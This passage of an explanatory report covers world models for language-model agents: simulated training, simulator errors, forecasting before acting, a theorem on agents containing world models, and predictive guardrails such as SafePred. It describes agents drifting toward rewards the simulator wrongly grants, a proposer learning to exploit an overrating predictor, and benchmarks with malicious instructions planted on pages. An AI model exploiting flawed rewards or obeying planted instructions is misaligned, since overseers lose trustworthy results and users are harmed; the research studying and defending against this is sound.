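The first two rows come from an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, calendars and files. The team reduced a small set of real recordings to starting states and requests, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. For each one, it generated a list of conditions that the finished task had to meet and based the reward on them. The world model used as the simulator had never trained on OpenClaw, but practising in these environments raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With Qwen3.6-Plus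 as the simulator, the agent gained 1.3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8 on AgentWorldBench, compared with 58.7 for the trained world model, so a moderate difference in simulator quality can determine whether training helps.

For tool use, the instructions added difficulties such as intermittent errors, results split across several pages, and batch operations that only partly succeed. An agent that practises with perfectly reliable tools may never learn to check whether a request worked. Controlled simulation raised the MCPMark score by 12.3 points, while plain simulation raised it by 3.1 and slightly lowered the Tool Decathlon score.

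The added difficulties may not explain the whole difference. The simulator's instructions also specified what tools and data had to look like for the task to succeed, and the Qwen team attributes the failure of plain simulation to too little grounding. Starting states with too little detail cause this problem. Suppose the task is to correct a customer's address in a database, but the starting state does not include the customer's record. The simulator has to invent one, and in the next attempt it may invent a different one or report that no such customer exists. The reward then depends partly on what the simulator made up. The trace-based simulator of Long and colleagues treats anything missing from its record of the current situation as unknown, not as absent, which should prevent at least some false error messages but can't recover the missing fact.

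For web research, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up but consistent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029 with real brands and imaginary models. The simulator acted as the search engine. Because the facts were invented, an agent could not answer from memory and had to search. It was also less likely to learn false claims about the real world, which can happen when a simulator invents results for real topics. On WideSearch, which asks agents to fill in tables from the real web, the agent's F1 score, a measure of how accurately it filled in the cells, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

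The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, this agent reached 45.6, while the one trained in the invented worlds reached 50.3. The simulator had instructions to "tease information without fully answering" in its search results, so the agent in the invented worlds had to open pages to find the details. By the end, that agent opened about four pages per task, up from 2.5. Real search results often contained the answer, and the agent trained with them went down to 1.5 pages per task.

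That habit probably explains much of the difference, since WideSearch rewards complete tables. The result is good evidence that a carefully designed environment can teach a useful skill, but weaker evidence that simulation is better than reality, because a developer might get the same effect by shortening a real search engine's results. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and the early part of training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a similar result from a system called Simia-RL, in which simulated practice beat real practice on office tasks, possibly because the simulator gave more consistent feedback.

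### How much real practice an agent needs

Li and colleagues compared synthetic and real runs more directly. They collected 1,000 successful runs from the real environment and 1,000 from their world model, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate one set, the other, or a mixture. In SciWorld, training on synthetic runs worked as well as training on real ones, and training on all 2,000 worked better than training on either set alone. In WebShop, synthetic runs were also competitive, and the mixtures gave the most stable gains.

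Li and colleagues trained the world model on 40,000 real runs in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop before using it to produce 1,000 synthetic runs, so the experiment does not show that a developer can do without real data. Synthetic data saves effort only if one simulator produces a large amount of it or trains many agents.

In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the same WebShop world model to test when real practice helps most. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 150 updates, each based on 16 groups of eight attempts at a task. An attempt succeeds if the agent buys a product that meets every requirement.

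| Practice schedule | Groups in the real shop | Success on 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real shop only | 2,400 | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 56.5% |
| Random half real throughout | 1,200 | 61.0% |
| 75 real updates, then simulator | 1,200 | 58.5% |
| 75 simulated updates, then real shop | 1,200 | 62.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a falling real share | 1,440 | 64.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a rising real share | 1,440 | 67.0% |
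| 30 real updates, then random half real | 1,440 | 68.5% |

The best schedules began in the real shop and then mixed real and simulated practice. Mao and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary, which agrees with the results of DreamGym and DynaWeb. The exact ranking of the schedules is less certain, because the winning one was at 52.5% only 30 updates before it reached 68.5%, and a five-point difference is only ten test tasks. DreamGym also used the reverse order, with simulated practice before real practice.

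### Learning from false successes

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including behavior that earns it only because the simulator is wrong, as with the Doom agent. In WebShop, an agent could be rewarded for a purchase that the world model accepts but the real shop's scoring would reject, such as an item in the wrong size.

Mao and colleagues counted such cases by replaying simulated attempts in the real shop. After 30 updates in the simulator, 37 of 1,024 attempts were false successes. After 75 updates, there were 131. False failures, where the simulator rejected a good purchase, stayed between 8 and 12. If the errors had been random, both kinds would probably have changed at similar rates. The one-sided increase suggests that training was steering the agent towards purchases that the simulator wrongly accepted, which can happen without any intention to cheat.

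One false success also affects the other attempts in its group. Suppose two of eight attempts buy the right kettle. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the simulator also accepts an attempt that bought the wrong size, the advantage of that attempt changes from −0.58 to 1.29, and training now encourages the mistake. The advantage of the two real successes falls from 1.73 to 1.29, so training encourages them less. (Mao and colleagues also weight attempts by their number of actions, which this example leaves out.)

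Across nine versions of the agent, the simulator mislabelled 4% to 14% of attempts, but 23% to 45% of the groups of eight attempts contained at least one wrong label. Among 434 groups with an error, the errors changed the advantages in 422. In the other 12, every label was wrong in the same direction. For example, if all eight attempts fail and the simulator accepts them all, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them.

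Replacing simulated rewards with real ones helps even if the pages remain simulated. When the same partly trained agent received 30 more updates, it reached 60.0% success with real rewards and 51.0% with simulated ones. In both cases the agent saw only simulated pages, although the world model based its predictions on the real history.

Checking every attempt would defeat the purpose of a simulator, so Mao and colleagues check only a selection. A small classifier estimates how likely each attempt is to succeed in reality, and the system checks the groups of attempts whose advantages would probably change most. Starting from an agent trained in the simulator, checking a quarter of the groups this way led to 61.0% success, compared with 53.5% for random checks. When training started from scratch, selective checking beat random checking by an average of only 2.5 points over three runs. With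 a related training method, the difference was two points on 500 tasks reserved for a final test, which chance could explain.

False failures can outnumber false successes. In ALFWorld, Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and 45 false successes. But a more lenient simulator can be much worse. In the prompted simulator that Long and colleagues tested, an agent succeeded at 97% of tasks but at only 3% on replay. That simulator would have rewarded nearly every attempt, whatever the agent did.

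### Practice in generated visual worlds

Text simulators are of little use for training an agent that has to move around and recognise what it sees. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a three-dimensional world from a written description and updates the picture 24 times a second as someone moves through it. Genie 3 is a world model by this report's definition because each new frame depends on the action taken, but training an agent in it requires a separate source of reward.

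SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced that November, is an agent that can practise in such worlds. It uses the company's Gemini language model to interpret instructions and reason about them, and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learns from recordings of human players and can then continue learning without them. One Gemini model generates tasks, another scores the attempts, and the results help to train the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind used this method in commercial video games and in worlds generated by Genie 3.

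The arrangement resembles DreamGym but uses pictures instead of text. It can fail in the same way if the scoring model rewards something that happened only because the generated world was inconsistent. At launch, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for a few minutes, which is too short for long projects.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

A language model can also simulate an experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest better ways of training other language models, such as a change to the architecture or the optimiser. Testing each suggestion means training a new model, which takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip for a fairly small model with 486 million parameters. The researchers estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such tests and cost more than $16 million.

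Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of the tests with predictions. Qwen3.8-27B proposes changes, and GPT-6 Sol predicts the result of each after reading records of real experiments. The prediction is a single number, the expected gain over a reference model:

$$g = b - \ell,$$

where $b$ is the reference model's error on unseen text and $\ell$ is the error after the change. The predictor therefore serves as both world model and scorer. The reward also penalises invalid or repeated suggestions and favours variety. LM2LM starts with 100 real experiments. At three points during training, another model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for some of the suggestions that the predictor rates highest. The system runs them and adds the results to the records, for a total of 200 real experiments.

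Lin and colleagues then tested suggested new training set-ups by running them. For ordinary language models, which write one word fragment after another, the untrained Qwen model's suggestions worsened results by an average of 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. After training, its suggestions improved results by an average of 17.1 thousandths, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol and 6.2 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 real experiments in its prompt. The share of harmful suggestions fell from 70% to 39%. When the researchers removed one family of models from both the training and the records, LM2LM still did best on that family.

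LM2LM's advantage over GPT-6 Sol was less consistent than the average suggests. It produced the better set of suggestions in only 52% of direct comparisons with the version that had 300 experiments to read, so its wins must have been larger on average than its losses. The saving was also modest once the cost of reinforcement learning is included, at $56,100 against $60,000. But the trained model can also make suggestions for other projects, and the savings compared with testing every suggestion are very large.

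LM2LM would probably have failed without the new experiments. In a version that kept only the original 100 records, the predictor at first picked the better of two suggestions 72% of the time. By the end of a longer training run, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The proposer had learned to make the kinds of suggestion that the predictor overrated. For example, it suggested a change to the optimiser of a small model called NanoChat. The predictor predicted a clear improvement, but the change made the model worse. Without a correction, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the suggestions for NanoChat during training. In the full system, a real test exposed the mistake, and the change's share fell to 8%.

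The choice of experiments mattered as well as their number. With the total still at 200, testing randomly chosen suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones reduced the average gain from 17.1 to 10.8. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training is about to reinforce the highest-rated suggestions, so testing them catches overestimates before the proposer learns to repeat them.

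## One network that both acts and predicts

Developers who use a separate simulator have to train it, run it before each action or during practice, and keep it accurate as the agent changes. They can avoid this work by training one network to both predict and act. In the simplest version, a language model first learns to predict how environments respond to actions, then learns to choose actions. After training, the network runs only as a policy, so whatever it has learned about consequences is an implicit world model.

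Zhu argues that this should work because an environment's response usually contains far more information than the action. A robot arm's action may be seven numbers, while the camera image that follows can have hundreds of thousands of pixels. A web agent's click likewise contains much less information than the page it opens. An agent that learns only to choose actions therefore learns little from each recorded step. Zhu also describes Fast-WAM, which learned to predict video frames and actions together. After training, it could act without generating frames and did about as well as systems that generated them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to predict, even if the agent makes no predictions when it acts.

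### Predicting as a warm-up for acting

Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, the household environment, and SciWorld, the laboratory. Their agent went through three stages:

1. It learned to predict the environment's next response, using 1,000 recorded runs.
2. It learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning and actions, again from 1,000 runs.
3. It practised in the environment with reinforcement learning.

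A comparison agent skipped the first stage. The warmed-up agent finished with a higher success rate in both environments, and its reinforcement learning was more stable. But it also got an extra round of training. It would have been fairer to give the comparison agent an extra round too, imitating more of GPT-4o's runs.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a larger test. The team started with an internal 35-billion-parameter checkpoint that had been trained as an agent but not as a world model. They gave it only the last stage of their world-model training, reinforcement learning on predictions. In each exercise, the model made a single prediction, with no tools to call and no task to complete. The team then tested the model on seven agent benchmarks without further training.

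| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal commands | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Web research | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | Digital assistant | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Digital assistant | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

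The last three benchmarks cover kinds of work that were absent from the prediction training, so the model did not simply memorise those environments. On BFCL v4, scores rose by 15.5 points on web tasks and 13.1 on tasks with several turns, but by only about two points in each of three other categories. This pattern is consistent with the model having become better at anticipating responses, although the three other categories started near 80% and had less room to improve.

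The team's explanation is that the model now predicts what an action will do and revises its plan before acting. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model reasoned that the server routed a message before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. Afterward, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the address to the table of known recipients, and completed the task.

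To see whether this was typical, the team found the turns where the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction of the next response. The predictions were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. The first figure matters as much as the improvement, because the model was already writing out predictions, most of them correct, before anyone had trained it as a world model.

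It is less clear whether better prediction caused the higher scores. The experiment has no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. The world model does a lot of checking as it reasons about simulated responses. In 129 samples, it wrote "Wait!" 1,347 times, about ten times per prediction. Practice at checking its own work could help a model on agent tasks even if it learned nothing new about environments.

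The starting point also makes the method look more effective. The released version of the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench without any of this training. The warm-up brought the internal checkpoint to 64.9 and 49.4, so it may have supplied much of what the released model gained from ordinary training. The experiment does not show how much a warm-up would add to a finished model.

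Prediction can also be part of the agent's own reinforcement learning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to predict the terminal's output while it learned to act. This roughly doubled the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Writing a forecast before each action

*Internalizing the Future* keeps the predictions in use by having its agent write a short forecast, as part of its own text, before every action. The forecast describes what is likely to happen, lists some milestones as keywords, notes what is still missing, and gives a percentage chance of success. For a question about where a film's director was born, the forecast might be that one search will find the director's name and another the birthplace. The agent then reasons about its next step and acts.

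The obvious way to train such an agent is to show it examples with forecasts and then apply reinforcement learning. The researchers found that this mostly taught it to produce text that looked like a forecast, with unreliable content. They call this the format-capability gap, and they try to close it by starting earlier:

1. **Mid-training.** This stage falls between general training and training for particular tasks. The researchers had 200 billion tokens of recorded agent work. At random points in some of the recordings, a language model that could see what happened next wrote a summary of it, with an estimate of the chance of success. The agent learned to write these summaries without seeing the future.
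2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A smaller set of examples taught the agent to put its forecast in a fixed format before each action.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent earned rewards for completing the task, for naming milestones that later appeared, and for accurate confidence.

With $q$ for the stated chance of success and $I$ for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), the reward for confidence is

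$$R = I - (q - I)^2.$$

An agent that is 80% confident gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. One that is 20% confident gets 0.36 or −0.04. For a given chance of success, the average reward is highest when the agent's confidence, $q$, equals that chance. Training also uses $q$ to reward individual actions, supplementing the single reward at the end of the task, so without the penalty for wrong estimates, the agent could earn more just by becoming overconfident.

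The researchers tested a small model with 2 billion parameters on seven sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia and on 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competitions. All the agents below were trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics column shows the average over 30 attempts per problem.

| Mid-training | Forecast before acting | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
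| Ordinary | No | 46.1% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary | IWM, an earlier method | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| With forecasts | No | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| With forecasts | Yes | 49.1% | 28.4% |
| With forecasts | Yes, with rewards for accuracy | 50.6% | 29.5% |

On the search questions, the fixed format added 3.9 points after mid-training with forecasts but only 0.9 after ordinary mid-training, which supports the idea of a format-capability gap. But mid-training with forecasts did not help an agent that then acted without writing forecasts, whereas the benefit remained for Fast-WAM and the Qwen warm-up when no forecast was required. The difference could come from model size or the kind of prediction, but nobody has compared the methods on the same model.

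The gains are modest for such a long training process. The full method beat IWM, a method from the earlier work that inspired Li and colleagues' warm-up, by 2.2 points on search. In mathematics, it solved 54 of the 90 problems at least once in 30 attempts, and IWM solved 52. The researchers also argue that predicting future states is not enough without the confidence estimate, but their evidence is thin. With ordinary reinforcement learning, removing the estimate lowered the search score only from 49.1% to 48.7%.

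These forecasts differ from the predictions of WebDreamer or the WMA agent in another way. The agent writes the forecast before it has settled on an action. In Zhu's notation, this corresponds to splitting the joint prediction in the other order:

$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g).$$

The first factor predicts what will happen given the task and the agent's usual way of working, but it does not take a proposed action as input. An agent can use this forecast to recognize that its current plan is likely to fail, but not to decide whether "Buy now" or "Add to basket" would be better. The researchers do not claim that the agent reasons fully about alternatives.

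### A theorem about capable agents

All these developers deliberately trained for prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, the goals and the agent, an agent that becomes good at many tasks must learn to predict even if it isn't trained to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent need not do so, because it can keep looking at the world instead of modelling it.

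- **Environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities never change, and every state can lead back to every other.
- **Goals.** A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a composite goal can offer a choice of sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
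- **Agent.** It is a policy that reads the history and a goal and picks an action without any randomness. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent.

The last condition is called a regret bound. If the best possible agent would complete a task 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must complete it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

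Take any state, any action and any possible next state, and let $p$ be the true probability that the action leads there. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the estimate is within about 0.045 of the true value. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the estimate is within 0.13 at the same depth and 0.042 at a depth of 1,001. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

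The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the more reliable agent's estimate could be wrong by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could meet the conditions without having learned that the outcome is possible.

### How the agent's choices reveal the probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Imagine a shop with a "check stock" button that returns "in stock" with an unknown probability $p$. The agent must press the button ten times, but first it clicks A to bet that "in stock" will appear at most $r$ times, or B to bet that it will appear more than $r$ times. Its first click shows which bet it prefers.

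If $p$ is really 0.7, the chances of winning are as follows:

| $r$ | A: at most $r$ | B: more than $r$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The best possible agent switches from B to A when $r$ reaches 7. Someone who knows nothing about the shop can infer from this switch that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range. A less reliable agent reveals less about $p$. A $\delta$ of 0.5 allows it to choose the worse bet when $r$ is 6 or 7, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole transition function.

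Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret bound. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's worst-case condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in very small environments.

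An agent needs many goals to reveal this much. A fixed policy for a single goal in that environment assigns one of five actions to each of 20 states, so it can carry at most $20 \log_2 5 \approx 46$ bits of information, while the environment could have up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

### The exception for immediate goals

The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents do not need a world model of this kind. Suppose an agent only has to choose the button most likely to open the checkout page immediately. It needs to know which button is best, but not whether the top two work 99% and 1% of the time or 51% and 49%. The same policy can be perfect for immediate goals in very different environments, so its choices put no useful limit on any single transition probability.

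The exception depends on the agent's goals, not on whether it deliberates before acting, so an agent that answers instantly can still fall under the theorem if it succeeds at long tasks. Language-model agents could therefore have a world model even if, as LeCun describes, they map states straight to actions. If they are capable enough at long tasks, that mapping must contain one.

### Objections and extensions

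Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and they seldom see the full state of an environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to cover both. The main cost is that a random agent must have a $\delta$ below 0.5. The reason is easy to see in the betting game. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B wins half the time whatever $p$ is, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent and reveals nothing. For random agents that see the full state, the new bound is

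$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta},$$

where the goals have a depth of $2n+1$. As $\delta$ approaches 0.5, $L$ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears. With $\delta$ at 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 and a depth of 201, the estimate is within about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for an agent without randomness.

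Another possible objection is that the goals in the proof are strange. Few people would ask an agent to press a button ten times and see a given result at most seven times. Each such goal also combines a huge number of acceptable sequences. Cifuentes partly answers this by showing that the agent only needs to be good at simpler goals. These goals are still artificial, but they test the realistic skill of judging which of two plans is more likely to succeed.

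The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is harder to accept, because it rules out anything permanent, such as a non-refundable purchase or a deleted file with no backup. The theorem therefore does not directly guarantee that an agent knows the effects of irreversible actions, which are the ones it most needs to predict. The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

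Richens and colleagues also distinguish their theorem from earlier ones that sound similar. They say the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that the best controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Other theorems show that a consistent agent behaves as if it had beliefs about the world, but those beliefs need not be true. The new theorem is stronger because it recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

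### Applying the theorem to language models

The theorem makes it harder to argue that an AI system could become competent at a wide range of long tasks without a world model. A developer who doesn't set out to build a world model may still create one, which matters when deciding whether to combine language models with world models or replace them.

The extended theorem does not show that today's language models meet its conditions. It requires a guarantee for every goal up to a certain depth, measured against the best possible agent, while benchmarks report average success on a few hundred tasks. The leading agents on WebArena-Pro still fail more than a third of the tasks, so there are probably some achievable goals on which they do less than half as well as they could. If so, the theorem would not apply to them. The small experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that good average performance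 may be enough, but a website has far more states than the 20 in that experiment. Direct tests of prediction are better evidence about current models. They show that the models know a lot but have large gaps, such as the particular rules of ALFWorld.

The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan, as Richens and colleagues say. Their proof shows that the information is in the policy, and it would apply equally to an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal. A real network could not store such a table for a rich environment, so it must compress the information, but it need not do so by simulating steps one after another. MuZero played Atari games well with almost no search once its policy had been trained on the results of earlier searches.

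*Qwen-AgentWorld* overstates what the theorem shows. It cites Richens and colleagues for the view that an agent able to predict an environment's response can "in principle perform no worse" than one that can't. The theorem does not compare two such agents. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse when they had access to a perfect simulator.

Some evidence beyond the theorem suggests that language models look ahead. The internal Qwen checkpoint wrote predictions before it had any world-model training, and in the mail server example its plan followed from its prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts. Researchers could test this by editing a forecast, for example to predict that a search will fail, and checking whether the agent's action changes. If it does not, the forecast probably had no influence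 on the action.

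## Checking actions for harm by predicting their consequences

An agent can also use a world model to avoid harmful actions. Most existing guardrails are reactive, meaning they check whether a proposed action is safe based only on the action and the current screen. That works for a click on a suspicious link, but less well when the harm comes later.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a project's code running and finds the wrong version of the Python programming language. Upgrading Python for the whole computer, a seemingly sensible repair, could break other programs that depend on the old version, and undoing the damage may mean reinstalling the system. A predictive guardrail is meant to identify this risk before the upgrade begins.

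### From a proposed action to a block

Most predictive guardrails follow the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking "buy".
2. A world model predicts what the action would lead to.
3. A scorer compares the prediction with a set of safety rules, such as a spending limit. (Researchers usually call these rules "policies", which has nothing to do with the policy that chooses an agent's actions.)
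4. The guardrail either passes the prediction to the agent as advice or, if the risk is above a threshold, blocks the action.
5. After a block, the agent proposes something else, and the guardrail checks that too.

Either the prediction or the rules can fail on their own. For example, a guardrail can miss a harmful $380 charge because the world model predicts a charge of $38 or because no rule covers spending. A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more harmless ones. Predictions written as text have the advantage that people can read them.

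### How SafePred works

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. This rule catches behaviour that breaks no specific rule, such as repeating a click that does nothing.

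For each proposed action, SafePred uses a language model as the world model. The model reads an outline of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then predicts how the screen would change in the short term and how the action would affect the task in the long term, including whether it would create an obstacle or do something irreversible. The model makes the long-term prediction without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable on a screen that may change at any time.

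The world model also lists the rules that the action would break, $V(a_t)$. A fixed formula $\phi$ turns this list into a risk score, and the action goes ahead only if the score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

$$r(a_t) = \phi\big(V(a_t)\big) \le \tau.$$

If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation of what would go wrong and a suggestion for a safer action, and it revises its plan for the rest of the task. In one case, an agent was about to enter the made-up password "password" to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code. After reading the guidance, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

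### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm has 100 desktop tasks in which the agent may encounter malicious instructions or make a harmful mistake. WASP has 84 web tasks with malicious instructions planted on the pages. "Compliance" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, as judged by a language model. SafePred and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, both ran on Qwen3-Max.

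| Guardrail | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm success | WASP compliance | WASP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but prediction may not be the main reason. In another test, guardrails labelled each step in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reactive safety model, 89.4%. A one-point advantage in labelling steps can't easily explain a 21-point advantage in finishing tasks. The guidance SafePred gives after it blocks an action probably explains more of it.

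The evidence on delayed harm, which was the reason for building SafePred, is thin. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent complied with the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. Removing the long-term prediction brought compliance back to 41, so the benefit amounts to three tasks. A general safety prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. (Chen and colleagues list SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks, and the other results imply about 25%.)

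The strength of the guardrail's model also matters. The team trained a small version, SafePred-8B, on 1,417 examples of larger models' predictions. With it as the guardrail, compliance on OS-Harm was 94%, but success was 23%, barely higher than with no guardrail. The 94% may be too high, because the training examples came from OS-Harm itself. The full system used nearly twice as many tokens as the agent alone and took about three times as long, which is about as long as HarmonyGuard took.

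A main cause of SafePred's failures was that its world model treated malicious on-screen text as a generic warning and so did not distinguish real threats from harmless content. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to vague rules, a problem that better predictions would not fix.

### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues ran a simpler test in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and the agent cannot undo it. Before checking out, the agent simulated the purchase in the fine-tuned world model. It bought the product only if the model predicted success, and otherwise continued shopping. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks. These are the success rates:

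| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

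Every agent did better with checks than without them, though most gains were small. GPT-4-turbo improved the most, nearly doubling its success rate with two checks, but the gain was about half as large when it could make fifty. Three other agents also did best with two or four checks.

It is not obvious why extra checks should do any harm. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposed purchase is right, $c$ the chance that the world model approves a right purchase, and $f$ the chance that it approves a wrong one. If these stay the same from one proposal to the next, more checks bring the success rate closer to

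$$\frac{qc}{qc + (1-q)f}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.18, about GPT-4-turbo's success rate without checks, $c$ is 0.9, and $f$ is 0.4. The limit is then 33%. If the agent uses up its checks and then buys without one, its success rate would be about 29% with two checks and 33% with fifty. Each additional check should raise the success rate by less than the one before, but should not lower it.

So something must change as the checks accumulate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the text that each check adds to the agent's history, which changes what the agent does next. The agent then reaches situations where the world model predicts the real shop less accurately, so $f$ may rise. The value of $q$ may also fall, since an agent whose best idea has been rejected is likely to propose something worse. Chance could contribute too, because the percentages suggest samples of only 100 to 200 tasks. Li and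 colleagues recommend two to ten checks.

### Advice compared with a compulsory check

SafePred and the checkout test both used older models as agents. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested newer ones, with predictions modelled on SafePred's. They compared three degrees of involvement:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
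- **Optional advice.** The agent can ask the world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Compulsory check.** The guardrail checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then revises the action, and the guardrail checks it again.

One test environment, HarnessAudit, has office-style workflows with limits on which tools and data an agent may use. The other, IS-Bench, has simulated household tasks with hazards such as water near electricity. Four models served as agents, and by default each was also its own world model. For the workflows, the table gives scores out of 100 for staying within the limits and for completing the task. The last column gives the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and passed all the safety checks.

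| Agent | Prediction | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% |
| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% |
| | Compulsory | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% |
| | Compulsory | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% |
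| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% |
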